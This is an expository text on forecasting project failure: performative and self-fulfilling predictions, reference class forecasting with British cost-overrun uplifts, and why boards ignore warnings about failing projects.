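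The cosmologist John Barrow raised this kind of objection in a 1998 letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement*, arguing that the fixed-point theorem Simon relied on does not apply to discrete things such as choices. Some social scientists go further. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Richard Henshel's view that the result rarely applies because real social behaviour is so unlike the continuous reactions it assumes. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves.

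For project forecasts, it matters a lot whether the forecaster knows the board's threshold for sending a rescue team. If a single board has a published 50% threshold, the failure rate drops abruptly when the forecast reaches 50%. But suppose the forecaster serves many boards whose unpublished thresholds are spread evenly between 40% and 60%. Raising the forecast by one point within that range then triggers the rescue at only one more board in twenty. Although each board still either sends the team or doesn't, the failure rate across all of them falls smoothly from 60% to 20% as the forecast rises from 40% to 60%. A forecast of 46.7% comes true because it is the average when a third of the boards send the team and have a 20% failure rate, and the other two thirds don't and have a 60% failure rate.

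This example also answers the regress problem. A forecaster who starts at 46% and keeps changing the forecast to match the last result would announce 48%, 44%, 52% and 36%, and end up alternating between 60% and 20%. Yet a forecast of 46.7% would have been correct the first time. The philosopher Roger Buck had supposed that correct public prediction depends on such a sequence converging. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood their theorem. The forecaster can calculate the correct forecast before announcing anything if the forecaster knows the curve, which is the hard part.

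In a 2025 paper, Perdomo proved that if the forecaster chooses the announced figure partly at random, an algorithm can learn forecasts that agree with the results on a chosen set of tests, however abruptly people respond. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases.

Under the 50% rule, the forecaster could announce 49% for about 73% of similar projects, chosen at random, and 50% for the rest. Sixty per cent of the projects given a 49% forecast would fail, as would 20% of those given 50%. The overall failure rate would be about 49%, which matches the average forecast, but an auditor who separated the two groups would find both forecasts badly wrong. A board would be unlikely to accept this, because chance would decide which projects got help, when announcing 50% for all of them would have cut the failure rate to 20%.

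There can also be too many forecasts that come true. Suppose the funders of a project withdraw if the announced chance of failure reaches 50%. With their money the project has a 30% risk, and without it the risk is 95%. A forecast of 30% keeps the funders in and 30% of such projects fail. A forecast of 95% drives them out and 95% fail. Both forecasts are self-consistent, and a forecaster who aims only to be right has no reason to prefer the one that saves the project. (The Brier score actually favours 95%, because a nearly certain result is easier to predict.)

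Oesterheld and colleagues give a smoother example, in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Their response curve has self-consistent forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%. A prediction of 50% leads to a 47.6% chance of a run, and a prediction of 70% leads to 71.8%. So if the newspaper started on either side of 60% and repeatedly adjusted its forecast, it would move away from 60%, towards 10% or 90%. They also note that a curve has only one self-consistent forecast if its slope always stays between −1 and 1. The curve for the records project has a slope of −0.4, so it has only one.

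People may fulfill a prediction they dislike if doing so is rational for each of them separately, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests in its discussion of an AI system whose prediction of a falling stock market causes the sell-off. Similarly, a funder who expects the others to leave a project is better off leaving first, even if every funder would have preferred that they all stay. The forecaster can at least say that the risk of failure is 30% if the funders stay and 95% if they leave, which is accurate in both cases and makes clear that the decision is theirs.

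### Stable and optimal forecasts

A self-consistent forecast comes true, but it does not always have the lowest expected error. If the announced chance is p and a fraction g(p) of projects fail, the expected Brier score is

g(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − g(p))p²

For the records project, this is 0.6 − 1.6p + 1.8p², which is lowest at p = 1.6/3.6, or about 44.4%. With that forecast, 42.2% of projects fail, so the best-scoring forecast is 2.2 points too high. The slightly exaggerated warning prompts a few more rescues, which pushes the failure rate further below 50% and makes the results easier to predict. The score improves only from 0.2449 to 0.2444, but this still rewards a forecaster for announcing an inaccurate figure.

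Perdomo and colleagues defined the two ideas for predictive models in general. Write θ for the settings of a model, D(θ) for the data that result when that model is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss, or error, on a case Z. The *performative risk* of the model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other settings give a lower PR(θ), where changing the settings changes both the predictions and the data. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if no other settings would do better on the data that θ* produced. This second comparison holds the data fixed, so retraining on them returns the same model. For a single announced chance with the Brier score, the stable forecast is the self-consistent one, because if 42.9% of projects are failing, a forecast of 42.9% scores best. A full model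 may be stable and still be wrong about individual projects if it is too simple to tell them apart.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the difference as one between learning, which means fitting current conditions better, and steering, which means changing conditions so that they become easier to predict. A forecaster for the records project who raises the forecast from 42.9% to 44.4% does worse at learning, because the expected score would rise from 0.2449 to 0.2451 if the failure rate stayed at 42.9%. But raising the forecast also steers the failure rate down to 42.2%, which lowers the expected score to 0.2444.

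Steering can also work in the other direction. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose, similarly, that troubled projects fail 70% of the time and sound ones 30% if the forecaster gives every project a 50% chance of failure. Moving a forecast away from 50% changes the failure rate by a fifth as much in the same direction, because money and staff go to projects with better forecasts. The stable forecasts are 75% for troubled projects and 25% for sound ones, which match the resulting failure rates. But the forecasts with the lowest expected Brier score are about 83% and 17%, so the forecaster scores better by exaggerating. About 77% of troubled projects and 23% of sound ones then fail.

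The gap can be much wider than in these examples. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warned in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and Perdomo later proved that forecasts can pass every calibration test and still have the highest performative risk of any forecast. This can happen when funders follow the forecast so closely that g(p) = p, which makes every announced figure come true. Announcing 50% for all such projects makes half of them fail and gives a Brier score of 0.25, the worst available. Announcing 0% or 100% gives a perfect score of zero, but all the projects succeed in the first case and fail in the second, so nobody who cares about them would treat the two forecasts as equally good.

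Stability does have the practical advantage of being easier to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that an analyst needs only the results of the model in use, and can fit a new model to them to see whether it does any better. To check optimality, the analyst would have to know how every other model would have performed on the data its own forecasts would have led to, and those data do not exist.

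De Unánue and Sobrino reject the search for an equilibrium and would judge a model by what it achieves for the institution. The costs in the table support this approach for the board, since the two most accurate forecasts both leave the authority worse off than a plain warning of 60%. This is a good reason not to choose the board's forecast by its accuracy after release, but the treasurer still needs a number that comes true.

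### A forecast for each action

The board could avoid much of this difficulty if the forecaster gave it the risk under each action it might take. Kim and Perdomo (2022) developed the theory for this in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. They write p\*(x, ŷ) for the chance of the outcome in a case with known features x if someone makes the decision ŷ. For the records project, x might include month-ten spending and the number of late milestones, and ŷ is either "carry on", for which p\* is 60%, or "send the team", for which it is 20%. The 60% is the unwarned risk, provided the board would have carried on if it had received no forecast.

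With both figures, the board can work out that sending the team lowers the expected loss from failure by 4 million euros, from 6 million to 2 million. The team costs 1.5 million, so sending it saves 2.5 million on average. A board that understands this will send the team every time. Across a hundred projects the total cost is 350 million, the same as when the forecaster announced certain failure, but now every figure the forecaster gave is true.

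Kim and Perdomo mainly study decision makers who want different things. One may want accurate forecasts, another the fewest possible failures, and a third may weigh failures against the cost of preventing them. With a single announced figure, each aim can require a different model. But p\* lets all of them find their best decision, because it gives the risk under every action and each can then apply their own priorities. The true p\* may be far too complicated to learn. Kim and Perdomo proved that a simpler approximation, which they call a performative omnipredictor, gives near-optimal decisions for a whole set of aims, and that an algorithm can learn it from cases with randomly assigned decisions. Few organisations assign rescues at random, and it is much harder to estimate the effects of rescues without random assignment.

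The theory assumes *outcome performativity*, meaning that the decision can change the result but not the features x. For instance, a prediction about whether a pupil will graduate may affect whether they do, but it cannot change their past test scores. Similarly, a forecast cannot affect the month-ten project accounts it uses, unless the team prepared them with the forecast in mind. The theory also treats each case separately, so the forecaster has to account for any harm to the projects that supply the rescue team.

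Forecasting the risk of failure separately for each action can also change which projects get help. Suppose the authority has two projects. A new payroll system has a 50% risk of failure, which a rescue would cut to 26%. A plan to merge two hospital laboratories has a 90% risk, which a rescue would cut to 85%. A failure again costs 10 million euros, and a rescue costs 1.5 million.

| Project | Risk without rescue | Risk with rescue | Expected loss avoided | Net gain from rescue |
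|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll system | 50% | 26% | 2.4 million | 0.9 million |
| Laboratory merger | 90% | 85% | 0.5 million | −1.0 million |

A board that ranks projects by risk would rescue the laboratory merger and lose a million euros on average, whereas ranking them by the benefit of a rescue would lead it to choose the payroll system and gain 0.9 million. At these prices, a rescue is worth paying for only if it lowers the risk of failure by at least 15 percentage points, however high the risk was to begin with. A project may have a 90% risk of failure because of something a rescue team cannot fix, such as a law that forbids the merger.

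Cancelling a project like that may be the cheapest choice. But cancellation counts as failure, so the forecast chance of failure if the board cancels is always 100%. The board will see cancelling as the worst option unless the forecaster also states the remaining cost and the expected benefit.

Many public bodies rank people by risk anyway, because they can estimate risk from existing records without running an experiment. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) tested whether ranking by risk works, using data from five randomised trials. The trials measured household spending after large grants to very poor families in India, earnings after an American job-training programme, throat pain four hours after surgery in patients given a licorice solution, headaches a year after the start of an acupuncture trial, and test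 scores of kindergarten pupils in small classes in Tennessee.

In most of the trials, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained. Ranking people by benefit did substantially better than ranking them by risk when Sharma and Wilder gave the model part of the results in advance, to imitate very good estimates of each person's benefit. It often still did better after they biased the estimates by removing the treated people who had gained most and the untreated people who stood to gain least. It usually did better even if the policymaker cared most about helping the worst off. But in most of the trials, the information available beforehand was not enough to estimate accurately who would benefit.

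None of these trials involved projects, and an organisation that finishes a dozen projects a year can estimate benefit much less reliably. But the board seldom needs an exact figure. If experienced managers judge that a rescue would remove between 20 and 35 points of risk, the whole range is above the 15 points needed and the board can go ahead. If their range runs from 5 to 25 points, the board should find out more about the cause of the trouble before it pays for a team. Ranking by risk is a reasonable way to choose which projects to examine first, since no rescue can remove 15 points of risk from a project that has only a 10% risk.

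People can also react to forecasts that give the risk of failure under each possible action. A supplier who learns that a rescue would cut the risk from 60% to 20% knows how much the rescue is worth to the authority and may charge more for it. Nobody can check the forecast for an action the board rejects, because there will be no result to compare it with. Some readers can't use a list of options because they don't make the decision.

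Central banks face a similar choice when they publish economic forecasts. They can assume a particular interest-rate policy or include the policy they expect to follow. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) cites a 2005 study by Jon Faust and Eric Leeper that compared how much the public learns from each kind of forecast. A project forecaster can often give each audience the kind it needs by releasing the two at different times. The board first receives the risk under each action. Once it has agreed to pay for the rescue team, the forecaster tells the treasurer that the risk is 20%, without having to guess the board's response. If the funders might still react to that 20%, the forecaster needs a response curve only for them. The log should record which quantity each figure represents, so that an auditor who finds "60%" and "20%" for the same project in the same month doesn't take one of them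 for a mistake.

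## Building the first forecast from past projects

When a board approves a project, it has no monthly accounts or late milestones to judge it by, so the first forecast has to come from other projects. Their results give a rough estimate of the unwarned risk, provided that those projects had much the same reviews and audits as the new one will have, and no forecasting system. (Records that earlier forecasts have shaped need more care.)

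Kahneman and Tversky outlined reference class forecasting in 1979 as a remedy for the planning fallacy. Flyvbjerg later applied the method to large transport projects, and in 2003 the British government became the first to require it.

### From ten old projects to a budget

Suppose the health authority finds ten finished patient-records systems that resemble its own. These are its reference class. For each one, the authority compares the final cost with the estimate at approval, leaving out contingency and inflation. In order, the ten overruns are:

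−15%, −5%, 0%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 75%, 130%

This list is the distribution. Five of the ten projects went more than 10% over budget, so a new project of this kind has about a 50% chance of exceeding the authority's cost limit of 44 million euros, assuming its budget of 40 million euros contains no contingency.

Projects can also fail by arriving late or being abandoned. If five of the ten projects failed on cost and two of the other five arrived more than three months late, seven of the ten failed. If the authority also knows of two similar systems that their owners abandoned, the failure rate is nine in twelve, or 75%. A class made up only of finished projects leaves out the abandoned ones. The forecaster also has to count failed projects instead of adding the failure rates for cost and delay, because many late projects also fail on cost and would be counted twice.

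The authority then places its own project in the distribution. Suppose six of the ten boards approved their projects before anyone had agreed the design, and those projects had cost overruns of 10%, 10%, 30%, 45%, 75% and 130%. Four of these six broke a 10% limit, and so did one of the other four. The forecast chance that the records project will break the limit is then 67% if it has no agreed design and 25% if it has one. Managers who think their project will do better than the class should have to produce evidence like this, since nearly every team believes its project is different.

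Finally, the board decides how much risk of an overrun it will accept and raises the budget to match. The increase is called the uplift.

| What the board wants | Uplift | Budget (million euros) | Past projects that would have kept to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even chance of an overrun | 15% (the median) | 46 | 5 of 10 |
| Enough for the average cost | 30% (the mean) | 52 | 7 of 10 |
| A one-in-five chance of an overrun | 45% | 58 | 8 of 10 |

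The mean is twice the median because a few projects went very badly. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) advised the British transport ministry to use the mean, because a large enough portfolio should then stay within its total budget. An authority that funded ten of these projects at the median would set aside 460 million and could expect to spend 520 million.

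The choice of budget also changes the forecast. If the board approves 58 million and again allows 10% on top, only the two worst projects in the class would have failed on cost. The chance of failure therefore drops from 50% to 20%, even though no one has changed how the work is done.

Choosing the class is the hardest part. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles on the method and describes a trade-off that Servranckx and others found in 52 projects. Matching on more characteristics made the forecasts more accurate but left fewer projects in each class, which made the results less reliable. The 67% figure above is based on six projects. Even in the full list, removing the worst project would cut the mean overrun from 30% to 19%.

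In practice, 20 to 30 similar projects may be enough, according to *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020), but De Reyck and colleagues wanted better evidence for that. If the true failure rate is 50%, a sample of 25 projects will show a rate below 40% or above 60% nearly a quarter of the time. Someone outside the project should write down the rule for including past projects before seeing their overruns, because a sponsor who picks the projects can leave out the embarrassing ones.

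### British uplifts by project type and stage

British transport planners usually look up the uplift for their project's type and stage in the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) instead of building their own reference class. They add the uplift to the base cost, then test how other uplifts would change the case for the project. The stages are three successive business cases: a strategic outline, an outline, and a full case shortly before construction. The last column comes from Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy whose data the department used.

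| Project type | Strategic outline case | Outline case | Full case | Overrun that 80% of projects stayed within, from the full case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% | 37% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55% | 32% | 28% | 62% |
| Stations and other buildings | 70% | 48% | 44% | 84% |
| IT | 69% | 50% | 42% | 50% |
| Land and property | 33% | 14% | 0% | 11% |
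| Trains and other rolling stock | 61% | 38% | 35% | 64% |

These uplifts come from the May 2024 edition of the Department for Transport's *TAG unit A1-2 scheme costs*. Its web page now lists that edition as the previous one, so anyone using the figures should check them against the replacement.

The uplifts are average overruns after removing the most extreme 5% of projects at each end. De Reyck and colleagues warned that this could hide the possibility of extreme results in future. Dropping the best and worst of the ten records projects would lower their mean overrun from 30% to 23%.

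For roads, the department used the consultants' data on 202 British projects. The other uplifts come from international data, which makes a large difference for IT. The international class has 5,303 IT projects with an average overrun of 42%, but the 171 British ones averaged 9%. A £40 million British IT project would need a budget of £56.8 million under the first figure and £43.6 million under the second. De Reyck and colleagues suggested testing whether British IT projects really differ, as the consultants had done for roads, rail and fixed links.

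The early-stage figures are probably less specific to each project type than they look. In the consultants' tables, the 80% level for each of five project types (roads, rail, bridges and tunnels, buildings, and rolling stock) is exactly 17 percentage points higher at the outline case than at the full case, and 61 points higher at the strategic outline case than at the full case. Five separate sets of projects would be very unlikely to produce the same differences by chance, so the consultants seem to have applied one general adjustment to all of them.

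A panel that examined the ministry's methods wrote in the *Transport Appraisal Review* that estimates of optimism bias "are of little value unless they accurately differentiate between projects". The panel wanted planners to look at details such as geology, permissions and likely causes of delay. It had also heard of cost estimates that relied on extremely outdated information.

The Department for Transport uses the 2024 uplifts to check whether a project would still be worth building if its costs rose as much as costs have in the past, not to set the budget. For contingency in the budget, it prefers the project's own risk assessment, which lists specific risks with a cost and a probability for each. Planners who add an uplift to an estimate that already includes contingency may count the same risks twice.

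### Did the British policy work?

The best-known test of the policy is Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (2021). She studied 107 transport projects, each costing more than $100 million, approved by governments after 2003 and finished before 2019. The 39 British projects used reference class forecasting, and the 68 American ones used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of possible costs from assumed ranges. Park measured inflation-adjusted overruns against the estimate at construction approval, including contingency, and counted a project as successful if it had no overrun.

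The average British overrun was 38% before the policy and 5% after it. In Britain 62% of projects kept to their budgets, compared with 53% in the United States. The American result is worse than it looks, because American budgets are supposed to give projects a 70% chance of staying within them, and British budgets only 50%.

The "before" figure is the weakest part of the study. British departments no longer held records of the earlier projects, so Park took the 38% from a 2002 review by the consultancy Mott MacDonald for the Treasury. That review covered 50 large public projects from the previous twenty years and was not specific to transport, whereas 35 of Park's 39 British projects were roads. She also treats the 38% as exact in her statistical test, although an average of 50 very different projects has a wide margin of error. Better contracts or engineering could also have contributed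 to the fall.

The results also differed by contract type. Overruns on conventional contracts fell from 47% to 4%, but on privately financed projects they rose from 1% to 9%. The earlier review included only 11 privately financed projects and Park's sample only eight, so the rise may be due to chance.

Comparing the two countries avoids the problem of old data, but Britain and the United States differ in more than their forecasting methods. To compare overruns directly, Park raised the British budgets to the level that should give a 70% chance of success. The average British project then came in 4.7% under budget, while the average American project came in 7.7% over. The difference was statistically significant for all projects (p = 0.03) but not at the usual 5% level for roads alone (p = 0.09).

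Park's sample leaves out cancelled projects and projects still under construction. It includes a road approved in 2014 that opened on time in 2018, but not one approved the same day that ran three years late. The omission probably makes both countries' results look better than they were.

Park describes the 62% success rate as beating the British target by 12 points. If the budgets had really given projects a 50% chance of success, about half would have kept to them. With only 39 projects, the difference could easily be luck, but if it isn't, the budgets were slightly too generous. The American shortfall is too large to be explained by luck, and is good evidence that American budgets offered less certainty than officials believed.

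### A lower overrun can come with a higher cost

A fall in overruns from 38% to 5% does not necessarily mean that projects cost less. Suppose a project has a base estimate of 100 and a final cost of 138, an overrun of 38%. If the board raises the budget to 132 and the final cost is still 138, the overrun is only 4.5% because the budget is a much better forecast.

Now suppose the larger budget raises spending to 145. The overrun is 9.8%, still far below 38%, although the project costs 7 more than it would have with the smaller budget. Spending would have to reach 182 for the overrun to return to 38%.

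| Budget | Final cost | Overrun | Result under a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 138 | 38% | Failure |
| 132 | 138 | 4.5% | Success |
| 132 | 145 | 9.8% | Success |

Park's before-and-after comparison can't distinguish between these cases. Raising budgets by about 31% would reduce an average overrun of 38% to 5% with no change in final costs. The more accurate budgets would still be useful, because a ministry that knows a road will cost 138 rather than the 100 first budgeted can decide whether to build it and what else it can afford. But showing that the policy saved money requires evidence on final costs, such as the cost per kilometre of similar roads before and after.

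The uplift may lead to some extra spending. Park cites Graham Winch, an expert on construction management, who argues that contingency money is more likely to be spent if it is available. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's simulation of safety margins produced the same effect. One remedy is to give the project manager the base budget and have someone more senior hold the uplift until a specific risk occurs. Flyvbjerg and others proposed a similar layered arrangement in a study of Hong Kong roadworks.

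Boards may also settle for an uplift that is too small to help. Flyvbjerg calculated in 2008 that a rail project needed a 40% uplift for a 50% chance of keeping to budget, and a 68% uplift for a 90% chance. Few politicians will ask for $1.68 billion after announcing a $1 billion railway. Cantarelli and colleagues worry that a compromise of 20–30% could be "the worst of both worlds", because the risk of an overrun would still be high and everyone involved would have some spare money to argue over.

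Planners can also cancel out the uplift in advance by lowering their estimates. If a planner wants a budget of 100 and knows that the ministry will add 32%, the planner can submit an estimate of 76. The ministry raises it to 100, the project costs 138, and the overrun is 38% again. When that project joins the reference class, its overrun is measured from the base estimate of 76 and comes to 82%, which pushes up the uplift for the next project and gives the next planner a reason to submit an even lower estimate.

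For this reason, Cantarelli and colleagues recommend that one team produce the estimate and another apply the uplift. The second team also needs to check the estimate, for instance by comparing its price per clinic or per kilometre with those of past projects, so that it doesn't add 32% to a made-up number.

### The dispute over why projects run over

*Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) names behavioural bias as the root cause of overruns, including both honest optimism and deliberate underestimates. The paper was a response to Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who had called the findings of Flyvbjerg and his colleagues "fake news" and "myths". Love, Ika and others argue that complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human foresight explain overruns better. They also point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that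 teams produce the estimates for large projects, whereas the original experiments on optimism tested individuals.

The main argument for bias is that the errors go mostly in one direction and have persisted for decades. If they were honest mistakes, estimates should be too high about as often as too low, and people should learn from them. About nine in ten of the British roads in the Oxford Global Projects data cost more than their base estimate, with a median overrun of 18%.

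However, those base estimates exclude contingency, so the planners may have expected to spend some of the extra money. A project can also cost three times its estimate but can't save more than 100% of it, so a planner who always gives the most likely cost will still see a positive average overrun. The IT projects in the same data fit this explanation quite well. Only about four in ten exceeded their estimate and the median overrun was zero, but a minority with very large overruns pulled the average up to 42%. Systematic underestimation therefore explains the roads more convincingly than the IT projects, although IT planners may still have been too optimistic about the chance of a very large overrun.

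Some of the disagreement is about measurement. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare the final cost with the budget at the decision to build, to judge whether the people who made that decision were well informed. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer to compare it with the budget at contract signing, which is usually later and higher. If a project has a budget of 100 at the decision to build, a budget of 120 at contract signing and a final cost of 138, its overrun is 38% by the first measure and 15% by the second. A forecast that a project will exceed an overrun limit should measure the overrun from the same budget as the limit.

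Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also objected that Flyvbjerg's original 258 projects were not representative. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that they had said so in 2002, and that the missing projects had probably done worse, since managers with bad results have more reason to withhold them.

Researchers can be too quick to infer bias. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke found no sign of optimism in their cost data and concluded, without direct evidence, that strategic misrepresentation must be the cause. Ika, Love and Jeffrey Pinto argued in 2022 that bias and error both contribute, which seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far.

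A forecaster can use a reference class without settling why past projects overran, as long as the same causes still apply. The past results include the effects of surprises those projects met, but not of kinds that none of them met. The cause matters more when the board decides what to do. If nobody has surveyed the ground under a tunnel, a budget uplift will pay for a surprise there, but a survey might prevent it. If the sponsor lowered the estimate on purpose, the board needs an independent one.

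The founders of reference class forecasting disagreed about whether it could help with deliberate underestimates. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that it had little potential where political pressure was the main problem. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it could still help if an independent agency did the checking. Park took her results as support for Kahneman, but larger budgets would reduce overruns whether or not the original estimates were honest, so her results can't settle the disagreement.

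### Accuracy in other studies

In most of the comparisons that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed, reference class forecasts were closer to final costs than conventional estimates were. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, reference class forecasting did best before the design was complete, and statistical models based on detailed estimates did better afterwards. But a study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found no urgent need for the method because the existing estimates were already good, and the method did not improve the estimates for a large public project in Denmark. Many of the studies cover few projects or a single industry.

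Park points out that earlier tests applied the method to projects that had already finished. Nobody working on those projects could react to the forecast, so the tests show how accurate it is when project staff don't see it. They can't show whether managers would have spent the uplift or planners would have adjusted their estimates in response.

Accuracy alone also cannot show that a forecast leads to better decisions. Glenn Jenkins and others applied the method to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. It would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also others that were worth more than they cost. On balance, it would not have improved the portfolio's economic performance. Hirschman feared that correcting only the costs would do this kind of harm.

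### What machine learning adds

A simple reference class gives every project in it the same forecast. Machine learning can use dozens of details at once to identify the most relevant past projects, and it can update the forecast as monthly data arrive.

One common technique is gradient boosting. For the ten records projects, the model would start by predicting the average overrun of 30% for each. It would then search for a detail that explains its errors, and might find that the six projects without an agreed design averaged 50% while the other four averaged zero. It would move its predictions a little toward those averages, for example to 32% and 27%, and then search for a pattern in the remaining errors. After hundreds of such corrections, a model can capture combinations of details that nobody thought to look for, but with only ten projects it would soon be memorising the projects themselves.

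Cantarelli and colleagues report that Natarajan (2022) combined this technique with reference class forecasting for offshore oil and gas megaprojects. Models trained on the reference class data forecast cost and schedule significantly more accurately than the reference class alone. This is encouraging for organisations with detailed records of many similar projects, but it is weaker evidence for a health authority. Cantarelli and colleagues expect models that depend on live project data to be less useful in IT and healthcare, where such data are harder to collect.

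De Reyck and colleagues thought machine learning could outperform reference classes by predicting overruns for individual activities or packages of work. But this requires a detailed plan, which few projects have when a board first considers them. A sensible approach is to start with the reference-class forecast and use a model to adjust it as the plan becomes more detailed and the monthly accounts come in.

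Anyone buying such a model should ask how well it predicted projects its developers did not use to build it. De Reyck and colleagues wanted such a test even for the simple British uplifts. The fairest test trains the model on older projects and checks its predictions on newer ones, since that is how the buyer will use it. A random split can put one phase of a hospital project in the training data and another in the test data, so the model has in effect already seen part of the answer. The developers also have to remove any information that nobody had at the time of the forecast, such as the final number of contract changes.

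The model should then have to beat the reference class on the same projects. Suppose half of 100 newer projects fail. Giving each a 50% chance of failure produces a Brier score of 0.25. Now suppose 60 of the projects have no agreed design, and 40 of those fail, compared with 10 of the other 40. Forecasts of 67% for the first group and 25% for the second score about 0.21. Anyone can split the class this way in a spreadsheet, so a vendor's model has to score below 0.21 to justify its price.

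## Getting the warning heard and answered

A board can read an accurate forecast of failure and carry on as before. Sometimes that is the right decision, because a project that should never have started can still be worth finishing. But boards also carry on for worse reasons, and some warnings never reach anyone who could act on them.

### Why people continue with failing projects

Researchers have suggested more than thirty causes of escalation of commitment. In *The critical point* (2013), Meyer picks out the four that come up most often: money already spent, the wish to justify an earlier decision, nearness to completion, and optimism.

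The best-known evidence on sunk cost, or money already spent, is a 1985 experiment by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer. Participants played an airline executive deciding whether to put a million dollars into a failing project. About 80% agreed if the company had already spent nine million on it, compared with about 17% if it had spent nothing. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 sunk-cost experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger for IT projects.

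These experiments may exaggerate the effect of the spending itself. A project that has used nine-tenths of its budget is usually close to completion, and Ting (2009), in *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment*, argues that people may be responding to how close it is. Many experiments also tell participants what a project has cost but not what it will earn, so a decision to continue that looks wasteful could be a good investment. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the convincing cases mostly involve organisations and probably have causes other than psychology, such as competition. A department that cancels a project may lose the money to a rival department, which gives it a reason to continue regardless of how much it has already spent.

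People may also continue because stopping would mean admitting that they chose badly. Staw gave this explanation in 1976, though recent attempts to repeat his experiment have failed or had mixed results. However, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled the results of earlier research on escalation and concluded that a threat to the decision maker's ego was one of the most powerful causes.

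Reputation may explain more than self-image does. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity*, reports three preregistered studies in which people persisted mainly to protect their reputations and relationships. Escalation faded when they had no audience or obligations. Mattei also found that voters reward decision makers who stay committed, so an elected sponsor could believe the forecast and still have a good personal reason to ignore it.

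When a project is almost done, people can come to care more about finishing it than about its purpose. But there is also less money left to spend, which affects whether finishing is worth the cost.

Meyer tested this by asking 81 project staff from a South African mining company whether they would continue a project. It had a budget of 350 million rand and an expected return of 25%, but was now likely to cost 450 million, slightly more than it would bring in. Of those told that the company had spent 100 million, 84% chose to continue, compared with 77% of those told that it had spent 285 million. These participants were no keener to continue when the project was nearer completion, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

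The fourth cause is optimism. Decision makers may expect a troubled project to recover and meet its original budget and deadline, or they may expect unjustifiably large benefits from it. Meyer (2014), in *The effect of optimism bias on the decision to terminate failing projects*, ran an experiment with 345 people involved in project decisions and found that both kinds of optimism had significant effects on escalation.

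A similar experiment shows how hard it is to tell escalation from good judgement. In *The psychology of project termination* (2013), Meyer asked 482 people about a $25 million project that was expected to return $32.5 million, a gain of 30%. Its expected cost had risen to $33.5 million, so it would lose $1 million. Meyer described the project as clearly failing, but 64% chose to continue it. Those who did tended to agree that it would bring benefits the business case did not mention.

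Meyer varied the amount of past spending across participants. The table shows what the company would gain by finishing instead of stopping, after accounting for the equipment and material it could salvage.

| Already spent ($ million) | Still to spend | Salvage lost by finishing | Gain from finishing | Gain as a return on the money tied up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 10 | 23.5 | 5 | 4 | 14% |
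| 15 | 18.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 25% |
| 20 | 13.5 | 10 | 9 | 38% |
| 27.5 | 6 | 14 | 12.5 | 63% |

In every version, finishing the project brings in more than it costs. If the company could earn 30% on other projects, it should stop in the first three versions and finish in the last two. So participants who chose to continue were not necessarily biased, although some may have made the right choice for bad reasons. A board can do this calculation only if the warning includes the remaining cost and the expected benefit.

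### Managers who do not respond to bad news

Even a clear warning from an independent auditor can fail to change a manager's decision. Researchers use the term "deaf effect" for cases in which a decision maker doesn't hear, ignores or overrules a report of bad news and continues a failing course of action. *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear* (Sarens and Nuijten, 2016) traces the idea to interviews published in 2001, in which information systems auditors described managers who had ignored their warnings.

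In a 2006 laboratory experiment with students, Michael Cuellar, Mark Keil and Roy Johnson varied the credibility of an auditor who reported bad news about a project, in part by labelling some auditors as people who tended to "cry wolf". Participants found the message more relevant when the auditor was credible, and those who found it more relevant were more willing to stop the failing course of action.

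*A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) describes a later experiment that also varied the messenger's role. Each of the 105 undergraduates played a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems and had to decide whether to launch the system or hold it back for more testing. The reporter's credibility affected how relevant the message seemed, and so did whether reporting problems was part of the reporter's job. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) likewise found that people were more likely to disregard bad news from someone who lacked credibility or whose job did not include reporting it. Men saw less risk than women did and were more likely to disregard the warning.

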